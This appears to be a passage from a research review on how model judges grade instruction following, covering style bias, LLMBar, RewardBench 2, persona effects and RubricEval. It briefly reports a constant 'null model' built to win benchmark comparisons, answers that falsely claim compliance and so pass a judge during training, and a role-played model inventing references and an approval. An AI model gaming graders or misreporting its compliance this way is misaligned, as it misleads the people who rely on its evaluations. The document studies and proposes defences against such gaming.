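Suppose that a judge's impression of an answer is a·c + b·q, where c is how well the answer complies, q is its surface quality, and a and b are the weights the judge gives them. When it compares two answers, the winner depends on the sign of

a(c₁ − c₂) + b(q₁ − q₂)

If both answers comply equally well, the first term is zero and surface quality decides the winner, however small b is. A judge that grades one answer at a time on a scale with only a few points may never show so small an effect, because a slightly better impression often isn't enough to raise the score.

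In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style sways model judges, using 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, each with three formatting requirements. They produced answers that met the requirements, confirmed this with code, and rewrote the answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still meeting the requirements. Four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then judged the answers. The researchers told the models to consider only the formatting requirements and allowed them to declare a tie, which was always the right verdict because both answers complied. In direct comparisons, the models declared a tie for 2.4% to 7.3% of the pairs. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave both answers in a pair the same score 84.6% to 93.2% of the time.

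In a second test, on MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answer that a judge had rejected, using one of the three styles. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. The rates were similar for all three styles. Some of these reversals may come from the rewording itself, and testing a neutral paraphrase would help measure how many.

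Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also picked the compliant answer much less often in direct comparisons when the other answer, which broke one or two of the three requirements, was worded more assertively. They stayed about as accurate as before when they scored each answer separately. The effect was weaker when the answer broke all three requirements, which is consistent with judges relying on style mainly when differences in compliance are hard to see.

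Separate scoring is stable partly because it is coarse, which also means it can miss real differences. That matters less for compliance than for overall quality, since two answers that both meet a requirement should get the same verdict. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models have a strong order bias, and all four judges date from 2024. The 35% may therefore not hold for current judges, but the argument from the formula doesn't depend on the judge.

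### Credit for restating the request

An answer can also look compliant because it repeats the words of the instruction. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found this in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* when they compared ratings from a judge, the open model OLMo2-32B, with their own ratings of about 1,200 short texts. The judge and the researchers each scored fluency and instruction following from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for instruction following.

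In 176 cases, nearly half of all the disagreements about instruction following, the human rater gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these texts only elaborated on the prompt. For example, given the prompt "Explain a belief", one model defined the word "belief". The raters wanted an explanation of a particular belief and counted the definition as a weak response, while the judge gave it full marks.

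The raters were the paper's own authors, and another reader might accept a definition as a reasonable answer to such a vague prompt. But the raters agreed closely on the 30 texts that all of them rated (an average kappa of 0.82 across the measures), so they at least shared a standard. The judge's acceptance of definitions is a serious problem for measuring compliance, because a definition often follows a word like "belief" in ordinary writing, and a model could produce one from the topic alone. The judge may have rewarded the overlap in wording, or it may have interpreted the prompt more generously than the raters did.

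A more specific question, such as "Does the text explain one particular belief?", would probably help here.

### Criteria that judges do not apply

Specific criteria help only if the judge's verdict depends on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Judges compared each answer with one from a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted the overall verdict to the five criterion scores:

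overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + … + β₅·style + error

If a judge bases its overall verdict on the criteria, its scores on those criteria should predict the verdict with little error. A second version of the analysis added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a less simple way. The criteria still left 26.2% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 51.9% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 70.8% when it reasoned first and about 90% when it didn't.

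The experiment shows that writing criteria into a prompt doesn't guarantee that they determine the verdict. It doesn't show that fluency explains the unexplained variation, some of which could be random. The procedure also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a verdict, and the four judges are small or old by current standards.

Most of the criterion scores rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.93. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but a more complete answer should often be less concise. Correlations this high suggest that the judges formed one general impression and used it to score all five criteria. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores a lot but did not change the models' ranking.

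*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar findings. It reports that Hu and colleagues found that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they confuse distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. It also cites earlier work by Feuer and others, which found that judges give the criteria their own implicit weights.

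These criteria are broader than the items on a good list of requirements, so the results apply most to benchmarks where the judge gives an overall verdict, and to vague list items. A tester can check a list for the same problem by seeing whether a judge's answers to unrelated questions are more closely correlated than human graders' answers are.

### A constant answer that beat real models

A judge can also give high marks to an answer that has nothing to do with the instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. These results would have put it among the top-ranked models. The attack didn't require access to the benchmark's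 prompts, so keeping them secret would not have prevented it.

The text shows that a model can achieve a high win rate without reading the instruction. But the researchers designed it specifically to deceive model judges, so it is weak evidence that ordinary good writing easily sways them.

The paper calls for mechanisms against such cheating. Looking for identical answers to different prompts would catch the fixed text, but the paper warns that a language model could write less obvious versions. A control run in which the tester swaps the answers among the prompts and recalculates the win rate would be harder to evade. The judge would then see each answer with an instruction it wasn't written for. A model that follows instructions should do far worse after the swap, while the null model's win rate would hardly change. The control would also expose a model that varied its wording but ignored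 the prompts, because its answers would fit the wrong prompts as well as the right ones.

Checking verifiable requirements with code offers further protection. Grading each answer separately against a list of requirements may also help, but it still relies on a model judge, so testers should run the fixed text through their own setup before trusting this method.

### High agreement with people

Defenders of model judges can point out that the judges' verdicts agree well with human ones. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. In the experiments by Norman and colleagues, each of the 21 judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs. Such close agreement would seem hard to explain if judges mostly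 rewarded polish without substance.

But AlpacaEval is also the benchmark on which the constant answer won 86.5% of its comparisons. The two results are compatible because the correlation was measured on models that nobody had designed to fool the judge. Among those models, the ones that follow instructions best also tend to write best, so ranking them by either quality gives a similar order. The correlation shows that a benchmark ranks such models much as users do, but it is little evidence of how well the benchmark would rank a model that writes better than it follows instructions.

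Agreement on single pairs is more informative, but it can still hide large differences between judges. Llama 3.3 70B matched the human verdict on 84.1% of MT-Bench pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8%. Norman and colleagues also ran both on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and there Llama was right 66.4% of the time and Claude 95.6%. This gap shows how much the newest judges have improved at checking answers, an improvement that agreement with human preferences would hardly have revealed.

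The percentages also include agreement by chance. Norman and colleagues note that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. This correction doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so some of the gap probably reflects the judges' difficulty in recognising ties. This difficulty is itself a weakness if judges decide close pairs by style.

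Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with people validates a judge only if the human ratings measure the right thing. They looked at three papers that tested judges' ratings of fluency on SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. One gave the judge the original definition of fluency along with irrelevant material, another used its own definition, and the third gave none. A high correlation between the judge's ratings and people's doesn't show which quality they were both rating. If both rewarded polish, they would agree even when both were wrong about whether a text followed instructions.

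Human agreement is still useful for ruling out judges that often contradict careful graders. But when the better-written answer usually also follows the instruction, a judge can reach 85% agreement either by checking the instruction or by judging the prose. Researchers can distinguish the two only with pairs in which the better-written answer fails the instruction, like many of those in LLMBar.

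## How an assistant's manner or an assigned role affects the grade

Chat models write like an assistant by default, but a prompt can assign them a role, such as a cardiologist or a film villain. A grader may give an answer credit for sounding like a good assistant even though the user asked for something else. If the prompt assigns a role, playing it is one of the requirements, and an answer deserves credit for doing so. But a model may play the role so well that the grader overlooks another requirement the answer fails to meet.

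### Credit for sounding like an assistant

By 2023, several groups had tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked such claims by building imitation models. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean the workers usually preferred the imitation.

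The results were very different on questions with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the posted conversations lowered the base model's score to 15 and didn't improve its results on tests of general knowledge or coding. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions like those in Natural Questions raised the base model's Natural Questions score to 27, so imitation could improve a specific skill when the training data targeted it.

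The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's manner from the conversations. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. GPT-4 classed 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after training. In one example, the imitation model explains how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. Gudibande and colleagues found the answer completely inaccurate.

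These results show that a confident manner can hide factual errors from raters who aren't experts, but not that the models ignored instructions. The inaccurate explanation is on the right topic and in a suitable form, so a grader who separates compliance from knowledge could reasonably pass it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation improved instruction following, because the base models often strayed from the task and the imitation models didn't. But none of their benchmarks measured compliance separately, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

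A base model can give assistant-like answers without fine-tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put a system prompt and three sample exchanges before each query and let an untuned base model continue. They wrote the sample answers in a typical assistant style, with an opening that affirms the question, a detailed list, and an engaging summary with safety disclaimers. They had answers to 1,000 queries rated for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat tuned models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. None of the six ratings measures whether the model followed instructions, though, so an answer that broke a word limit could still score well on all of them.

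Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. At each position in a tuned model's answer, they checked how highly the base model ranked the token the tuned model chose. For Llama-2-7B, the token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of these were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant.

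This is weaker evidence about compliance than it may seem. At each position, the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, so it only had to continue an answer already on track. Compliance can also depend on very few tokens. In a 300-token answer, 5% is 15 tokens, and a single comma is enough to break a ban on commas.

The experiments by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that manner isn't the whole explanation. Besides training a model on answers without instructions, which gave the 43% win rate described earlier, they trained base models on one narrow task at a time. Llama-2-7B tuned only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the same model tuned only on maths word problems won 23.7%. The untuned model won 2.4%. Models with such narrow training wrote recipes and biographies when asked, although they hadn't learned an assistant's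 manner from their tuning data. (Training on chess games didn't help, with a win rate of 2.1%.)

One possible explanation is that developers had already mixed instructions into the pretraining text. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the tests on OLMo-7B, whose developers hadn't intentionally included any. Training it on poetry raised its win rate from 4.7% to 21.9%. This is further evidence that some ability to respond to requests comes from ordinary pretraining, but these win rates, like the 43%, don't measure how often a model met a particular requirement.

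All three studies change manner and content together. The later experiment by Tripathi and colleagues is more direct evidence that manner itself improves the grade, because its model judges chose between answers that followed the instructions equally well.

### When the role is one of the requirements

When a user asks for feedback "like a professor," the voice is part of the instruction, so a grader shouldn't ignore it. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, included 89 such prompts out of 1,054. Human annotators graded each answer on 12 yes-or-no criteria and then compared it with another model's answer on a seven-point scale.

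Other benchmarks grade only the role play. *PersonaGym* (2025) tested ten models on 200 personas with 10,000 questions. *MOA* (2025), a paper on training models for role play, lists PersonaGym's five tasks: choosing an action that suits the persona, justifying an action, speaking as the persona would, staying consistent when asked about the persona's attributes, and responding to provocative questions without toxic language. Model judges grade the responses, and the combined PersonaScore runs from 1 to 5. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), the scores ranged from 3.64 for Claude 3 Haiku to 4.51 for GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.1 tied with the much weaker Llama-3-8B. The tie may mean that playing a role takes little general ability, or that the grading is too coarse to detect the difference.

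The toxicity task adds a second standard to the score by giving polite answers higher marks, even when the persona is a bully who would probably answer a provocation rudely. The rule is sensible for a product that has to be safe, but it means a model can gain points for stepping out of its role.

There is no exact test for whether a response fits an assigned role. A grader can check a 300-word minimum by counting, but the role "cardiologist" leaves nearly everything open, since real cardiologists can be blunt or chatty. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people and a model judge applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of responses. The people's agreement with the judge on whether the register suited the task was only 0.36 to 0.54 (Cohen's kappa). One annotator's agreement with the judge on whether the style stayed consistent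 during a conversation was 0.06, close to chance. The people also agreed weakly with one another on these two questions.

Graders' agreement was between 0.77 and 0.83 on whether the answer reflected the assigned role's perspective and experience. Parts of a role can evidently be graded consistently once a checklist spells them out. High agreement doesn't show that the checklist describes the role well, because graders can also apply a poor checklist consistently.

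Designers have tried to make the boundary clearer. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) defines clear breaches of a role and partial deviations in advance. For an antagonist in a game, abandoning the role to become the players' guide is a clear breach, and softening its tone a lot when they appeal to it is a partial deviation. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores each sentence separately so that the grader doesn't overlook a single lapse in a long answer. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three model judges and an arbiter when they disagree too much. The arbiter can settle a verdict but, unlike written criteria, doesn't specify what the role requires.

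Models also meet some role requirements by default, without being given the role. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, reports that models followed their personas on 77% to 96% of decisions, depending on the model and the level of risk. It attributes much of this to personas that matched what the model would have done anyway. The persona of one character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, yet the model made the same reversal in the story with and without that persona. *ANIMASK* also found that a character can describe its persona accurately in an interview and still decide as the model would by default, so a benchmark that relies on interview questions would miss the mismatch.

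Distinctive fictional characters are probably better than ordinary professions for testing whether a model adopts a role. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned models characters such as HAL 9000 and the television manager Michael Scott, and found that the same models without a role scored poorly on fidelity to these characters. But a model asked for a guideline on heart failure may write much like a cardiologist without being assigned that role. Ji and colleagues scored style only for the answers with a role, so their high marks for register, above 90 out of 100 for several models, don't show how much the role contributed.

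### When the role makes other requirements harder

To test this, Ji and colleagues collected real requests in which users had assigned a role and prepared each one with and without the role. They added the same one to three verifiable requirements to both versions and checked the answers with IFEval's code. For all eight models, answers met every requirement less often when the prompt included the role. The share of prompts with fully compliant answers fell from 74.9% to 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 78.4% to 58.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 89.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the same tasks, a model judge rated most models' answers higher for expert depth with the role, so a benchmark that measured only expertise would have shown an improvement for those models.

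Answers were also longer when the model was assigned a role, but length explains very little of the drop in compliance. The odds of meeting a requirement with a role were about an eighth of the odds without one, and the odds ratio changed only from 0.124 to 0.127 when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. Compliance fell more for requirements that apply throughout the text, such as forbidden words, than for those on its outer structure, such as a title.

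Assigning a role can make a model more willing to do a task. In one reported case, a model refused to write a medical case study but wrote a detailed one when assigned the role of "Medical Researcher". It also included references and an institutional approval that nothing in the conversation supported.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar effect when they assigned fictional characters to seven models. On IFBench, which is also scored by code, the models were less accurate with a role than without one at most points in the conversation. The gap was smaller for larger models but didn't disappear. Over more than 100 rounds, the models gradually returned to their default behaviour, and this happened faster when users asked for practical help than when they asked the character about itself.

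This drift can make a compliance score misleading. In the conversations about the character, answers to general instructions improved as the role faded. A tester who left the role out of the requirements would record better instruction following, even though the model had stopped playing the role it was assigned.

### A broken requirement behind a convincing role

One request Ji and colleagues used asks for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German. The request bans commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. When assigned the role of "analyst", it introduced itself, gave the pattern, explained the parts and added advice on upper and lower case.

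| Requirement | What the analyst's response contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern for a 13th-month salary in German | A pattern and an explanation | yes |
| No commas in the response | Four commas, all outside the pattern | no |
| The role of an analyst | A professional introduction, explanation and usage note | yes |

A tester would have to run the pattern on sample text to confirm the first "yes". Whatever the result, the response as a whole fails because it breaks the ban on commas. The first comma is in the phrase that establishes the role, "As an analyst, I will provide".

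A grader could overlook the commas in the response because it includes a note that the pattern contains no commas "as per your instruction", which is true only of the pattern. He et al. found that claims of this kind led a judge to pass answers during training. Splitting the role into four requirements, all of them met, could also make the failure look minor, because it would raise the share of requirements met from 2/3 to 5/6.

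This experiment shows that a role can cause such failures, but it can't show whether judges overlook them because of the role. Code detected the commas, and Ji and colleagues had told their model judges to disregard breaches of formal requirements. To test whether the role affects judges, researchers would need to give them the same breach with and without the role's voice.

### Is the model only playing a compliant character?

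Someone could object that following instructions is no different from writing plausible text. A chat model is a text predictor trained to write as a helpful assistant by default. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis" inside models, which captures their tendency to stay in this persona. If the assistant is a character that does what users ask, a compliant answer is the most plausible text for it to write. On this view, a model that follows an instruction is only playing that character, and there is no other kind of instruction following to compare it with.

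The objection is right that an answer can comply even if the model wrote it by predicting what an obliging character would write.

A character has habits. An assistant, for example, typically explains its answers, corrects typing errors and answers questions that appear in a text. A model that writes whatever the character usually writes should fail when an instruction requires something else, such as copying a sentence with its typing error intact, while a model that follows the instruction should succeed. Both models would behave the same way on most requests, so requests that oppose a habit are more informative.

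*ANIMASK* applies this idea to assigned roles by calculating how often the model follows the persona when the persona and the model's default disagree. In an invented example, the two agree on 90 of 100 decisions, and the model follows both. On the other ten, it follows the persona four times. Its adherence is 94% overall but only 40% where the two disagree, and only the second number helps decide between the two descriptions.

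The results from Ji and colleagues suggest that a role's usual conduct often prevails over explicit instructions. Adding a role lowered the pass rate by 17 to 30 points, even though a model could have met both requirements, since an analyst can write without commas. Every model still met all the verifiable requirements in more than half of the prompts with a role, but without a control run that deletes those requirements, we can't tell how many of these answers would have passed by default.

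A defender of the objection could then redefine the character as one that always does exactly what the prompt requires, however odd the request. Call this description H₁, and call the description of a model that simply follows instructions H₂. For any set of answers D, Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

Both descriptions now give the same probability to every possible answer to every prompt, so the last factor is always 1 and no behavioural test could favour either. Evidence about the model's internals might still bear on which description is correct, but a measure of compliance doesn't need to settle that, because users would get the same answers either way.

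A model playing a character that complies only when a prompt looks like a test would answer differently in ordinary use from a model that simply follows instructions. Testers could therefore tell the two apart by their behaviour, but only with prompts that a model can't distinguish from real requests.

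## Testing the judge on answers whose verdict is known

A tester can measure how often a model judge is wrong by giving it answers whose correct verdicts people or code have already established. These answers form a judge test set. A judge that grades writing quality instead of checking compliance can still do well on ordinary answers, so the test set also has to include well-written answers that don't follow the instructions.

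### A polished answer to a neighbouring instruction

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar in 2023 to test judges on answers whose verdict is known. In each of its 419 pairs, only one answer follows the instruction. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing collections of human preferences. They designed the other 319, the adversarial pairs, so that the answer that fails tends to look better.

The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs. Each starts from an instruction I in a public dataset, for which the researchers find a neighbour

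I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in the dataset with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), and the threshold ε is meant to exclude instructions that ask for the same thing. For "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4", the neighbour was "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction. The answer to the neighbour came from a better writer, which was a person or a stronger model, depending on the dataset. The judge sees both answers next to the original instruction. In the cube example one answer is just "96", and the other is a tidy explanation that ends in the general formula 6s². (LLaMA-7B had actually answered 144, so the researchers corrected it.)

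In another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction, for instance by changing "smaller fish to fry" to "bigger fish to fry". In 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to look right without being helpful. The researchers made the remaining 46 by hand. In one of these, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The compliant answer is one sentence about an independence referendum. The other answer is a paragraph on the region's location, culture, economy and independence movement that does not mention the referendum.

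To keep only difficult pairs, Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair, with the answers in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the rest by hand. The adversarial pairs aren't hard for people. Two experts who hadn't helped collect the pairs graded a sample of 80 and agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of the 20 natural ones, the 94% agreement mentioned earlier.

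GPT-4, the best judge at the time, chose the compliant answer in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 32.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so ChatGPT systematically chose the wrong answer, although the filter guarantees much of this result by removing the pairs that ChatGPT got right.

Adding a few rules to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%. The main rule tells the judge to consider first whether the answer carries out the instruction, and only then how helpful or detailed it is. The before and after figures both average the four groups; if every pair counts equally, accuracy rose from about 71% to 81%. It reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a few questions specific to the instruction before judging. But asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy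 from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the explanations often favoured the better-looking answer.

A score of 73.1% doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 27% of ordinary comparisons wrong. If a share w of real pairs resembles the adversarial ones and the rest resemble the natural ones, its expected accuracy is

0.935(1 − w) + 0.731w

which is about 91% when w is 0.1. The trouble is that the extra errors would mostly favour whichever model writes better, and training a model for style would increase w for that model.

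### Which judges and prompts did better

Small open models tuned for grading are cheaper to run than large general ones. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four of them in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. JudgeLM-7B scored 82.4% on its developers' own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. But on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, all four did worse than guessing in every group, scoring between 16.5% and 46.8%. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, so LLMBar's filter may have selected the pairs it would get wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Auto-J was trained on human verdicts and did about as badly.

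In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger group of judges on LLMBar. They ran 38 general models with the same short prompt, which included rules against bias, and added a few reward models and tuned judges for comparison. They also used 200 pairs from MT-Bench, where the correct answer is the one human experts preferred. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of these judges.

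| Judge | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.5 | 88.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5 | 43.6 | 72.5 |
| OffsetBias, tuned from Llama 3 8B | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.5 | 58.9 | 73.0 |
| Prometheus 2, tuned from Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0 | 37.3 | 76.0 |

Tuning a model to grade can help or hurt. It raised Llama 3 8B from below chance to 79.9% on the adversarial pairs. But Prometheus 2, a version of Mixtral tuned to grade, scored 22 points lower than Mixtral on those pairs, even though it agreed with people more on MT-Bench. Anyone who chose between the two by their MT-Bench results would have picked the worse judge of compliance.

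Longer judging prompts can also lower a judge's accuracy on adversarial pairs while raising it on MT-Bench. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.5% with the short prompt, 78.8% with Arena-Hard's longer prompt, 75.5% with WildBench's and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's. On MT-Bench, it scored 3 to 4 points higher with each of the longer prompts than with the short one. The MT-Bench gain is less certain, because 200 pairs is a small sample and the gain mostly disappeared across 25 open models. The loss on adversarial pairs appeared with the open models too. Long prompts that ask for a detailed assessment may lead the judge to focus on general quality, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

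All these judges are from 2024 or earlier. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones, and two parts of the benchmark are relevant here. Focus has 495 prompts and follows LLMBar's method. The judge must pick the one on-topic answer from four. The other three respond to a slightly altered prompt. Precise Instruction Following adds a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u" to each of 160 prompts, and only one of the four answers meets it. The researchers used code to determine the correct verdicts and checked by hand that meeting the requirement hadn't spoiled the compliant answer. Guessing would score 25% on either part.

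| Judge | Focus | Precise Instruction Following | The latter, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 98.4% | 66.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 61.9% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2% | 41.9% | 0.23 |

The last column is (score − 25%)/(100% − 25%), the same normalisation used earlier for default pass rates. Claude Opus 4 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at rejecting off-topic answers but much worse at checking exact requirements, so a tester can't infer one ability from the other. Code can check letters and counts, but it can't check some requirements that need the same careful reading, such as mentioning a drawback in every paragraph. The high Focus scores are also weaker evidence against a bias towards polish than they appear, because the design, unlike LLMBar's, doesn't deliberately make the off-topic answers better written.

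### A judge that prefers plain answers

In most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the plainer answer is the compliant one, so a judge that always chose the plainer answer could score close to 100% without reading the instruction. This matters in practice because one of the rules that improved GPT-4's score is that an answer shouldn't contain more than the instruction asks for, and a judge could apply that rule by favouring short answers. But GPT-4 with the rules also improved slightly on the natural pairs, from 93.5% to 95.5%, which is some evidence that it didn't simply start favouring shorter answers.

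A tester can rule out both biases with a test set in which half of the compliant answers and half of the non-compliant answers are polished and the rest are plain. In the invented example below, two judges decide whether each answer passes.

| Answer | Correct verdict | Judge A passes | Judge B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, compliant | pass | 95% | 75% |
| Plain, compliant | pass | 75% | 95% |
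| Polished, non-compliant | fail | 40% | 10% |
| Plain, non-compliant | fail | 10% | 40% |

The usual summary of such results is balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ (accuracy on compliant answers + accuracy on non-compliant answers)

Judge A is right about 85% of the compliant answers and 75% of the non-compliant ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. Judge B's is the same. The influence of surface quality is

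surface effect = average pass rate of polished answers − average pass rate of plain answers

which is 67.5% − 42.5% = +25 points for judge A and −25 points for judge B.

A test set in the style of LLMBar would contain only the two middle rows of the table. On those rows, judge A has a balanced accuracy of 67.5% and judge B has 92.5%, so B seems far better. A test set of ordinary answers, in which good writing and compliance go together, would contain mostly the first and last rows, and A would seem far better. Neither test set would show that the two judges are equally accurate and equally biased.

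The bias can greatly distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each meet 60% of their requirements, but one always writes polished answers and the other plain ones. Judge A would pass 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 40% = 73% of the polished model's answers, but only 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 10% = 49% of the plain model's. Although the judge is right 80% of the time, it would score the two models 24 points apart when they follow instructions equally well.

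When a judge compares two answers, the compliant answer should be more polished in half the pairs and plainer in the other half, so that a judge that always chooses the plainer answer scores 50%.

### One requirement at a time

LLMBar tests how well a judge compares whole answers, but a judge with a list of requirements has to decide whether an answer meets each one. RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026, contains 3,486 verdicts of that kind. The requirements come from six benchmarks, including AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and InFoBench, and people wrote or checked all of them. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the researchers didn't plant any failures, so the mistakes in the test set are the models' own.

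People would have needed too long to label everything, so Pan and colleagues used models:

1. Four judges from different developers, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each answer against its whole list of requirements at once. The researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges checked the remaining requirements one at a time, with reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the easy part.
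3. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and decided independently. Where the two agreed, their verdict became the label, which gave the 1,452 items of the hard part. The researchers dropped the others.

GPT-4o, which benchmarks have often used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 55.97% on the hard part, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although it scored 84.41% on the easy part. On the hard part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-4.1 63.08%, GPT-5.1 72.28%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.04% and o3 84.81%.

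These scores depend heavily on how the researchers made the test set. When the four judges split over an item, at least one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy on the disputed items can't have been above 75% at that stage. This lowers the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with judges that took no part. o3's score is raised instead, because it helped to write the answer key. Pan and colleagues also had people label a separate pilot set, and o3 agreed with those labels on 79.9% of its disputed items. That is probably a fairer estimate of o3's ability than 84.81%, although the items and the measure differ. Gemini 3 Pro's score is more convincing than either, since that model neither selected nor labelled the items.

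The labels also contain errors. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 items and settled their differences by discussion. Their final labels matched the published ones on 85.0% of the items. A judge that always agreed with these people would have scored about 85% on the sample, so differences between judges near that level mean little. A judge that shared the mistakes of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could score higher than one that always agreed with people.

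The most useful result for practice comes from comparing two ways to run the same judge, either with the whole list of requirements in a single call or with a separate call for each requirement. Pan and colleagues tried both on a sample from the two parts, with and without asking the judge for reasons before its verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Reasons first | One call for all | One call per requirement |
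|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 63.40% | 75.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 70.44% | 82.17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 60.95% | 68.95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 69.90% | 77.38% |

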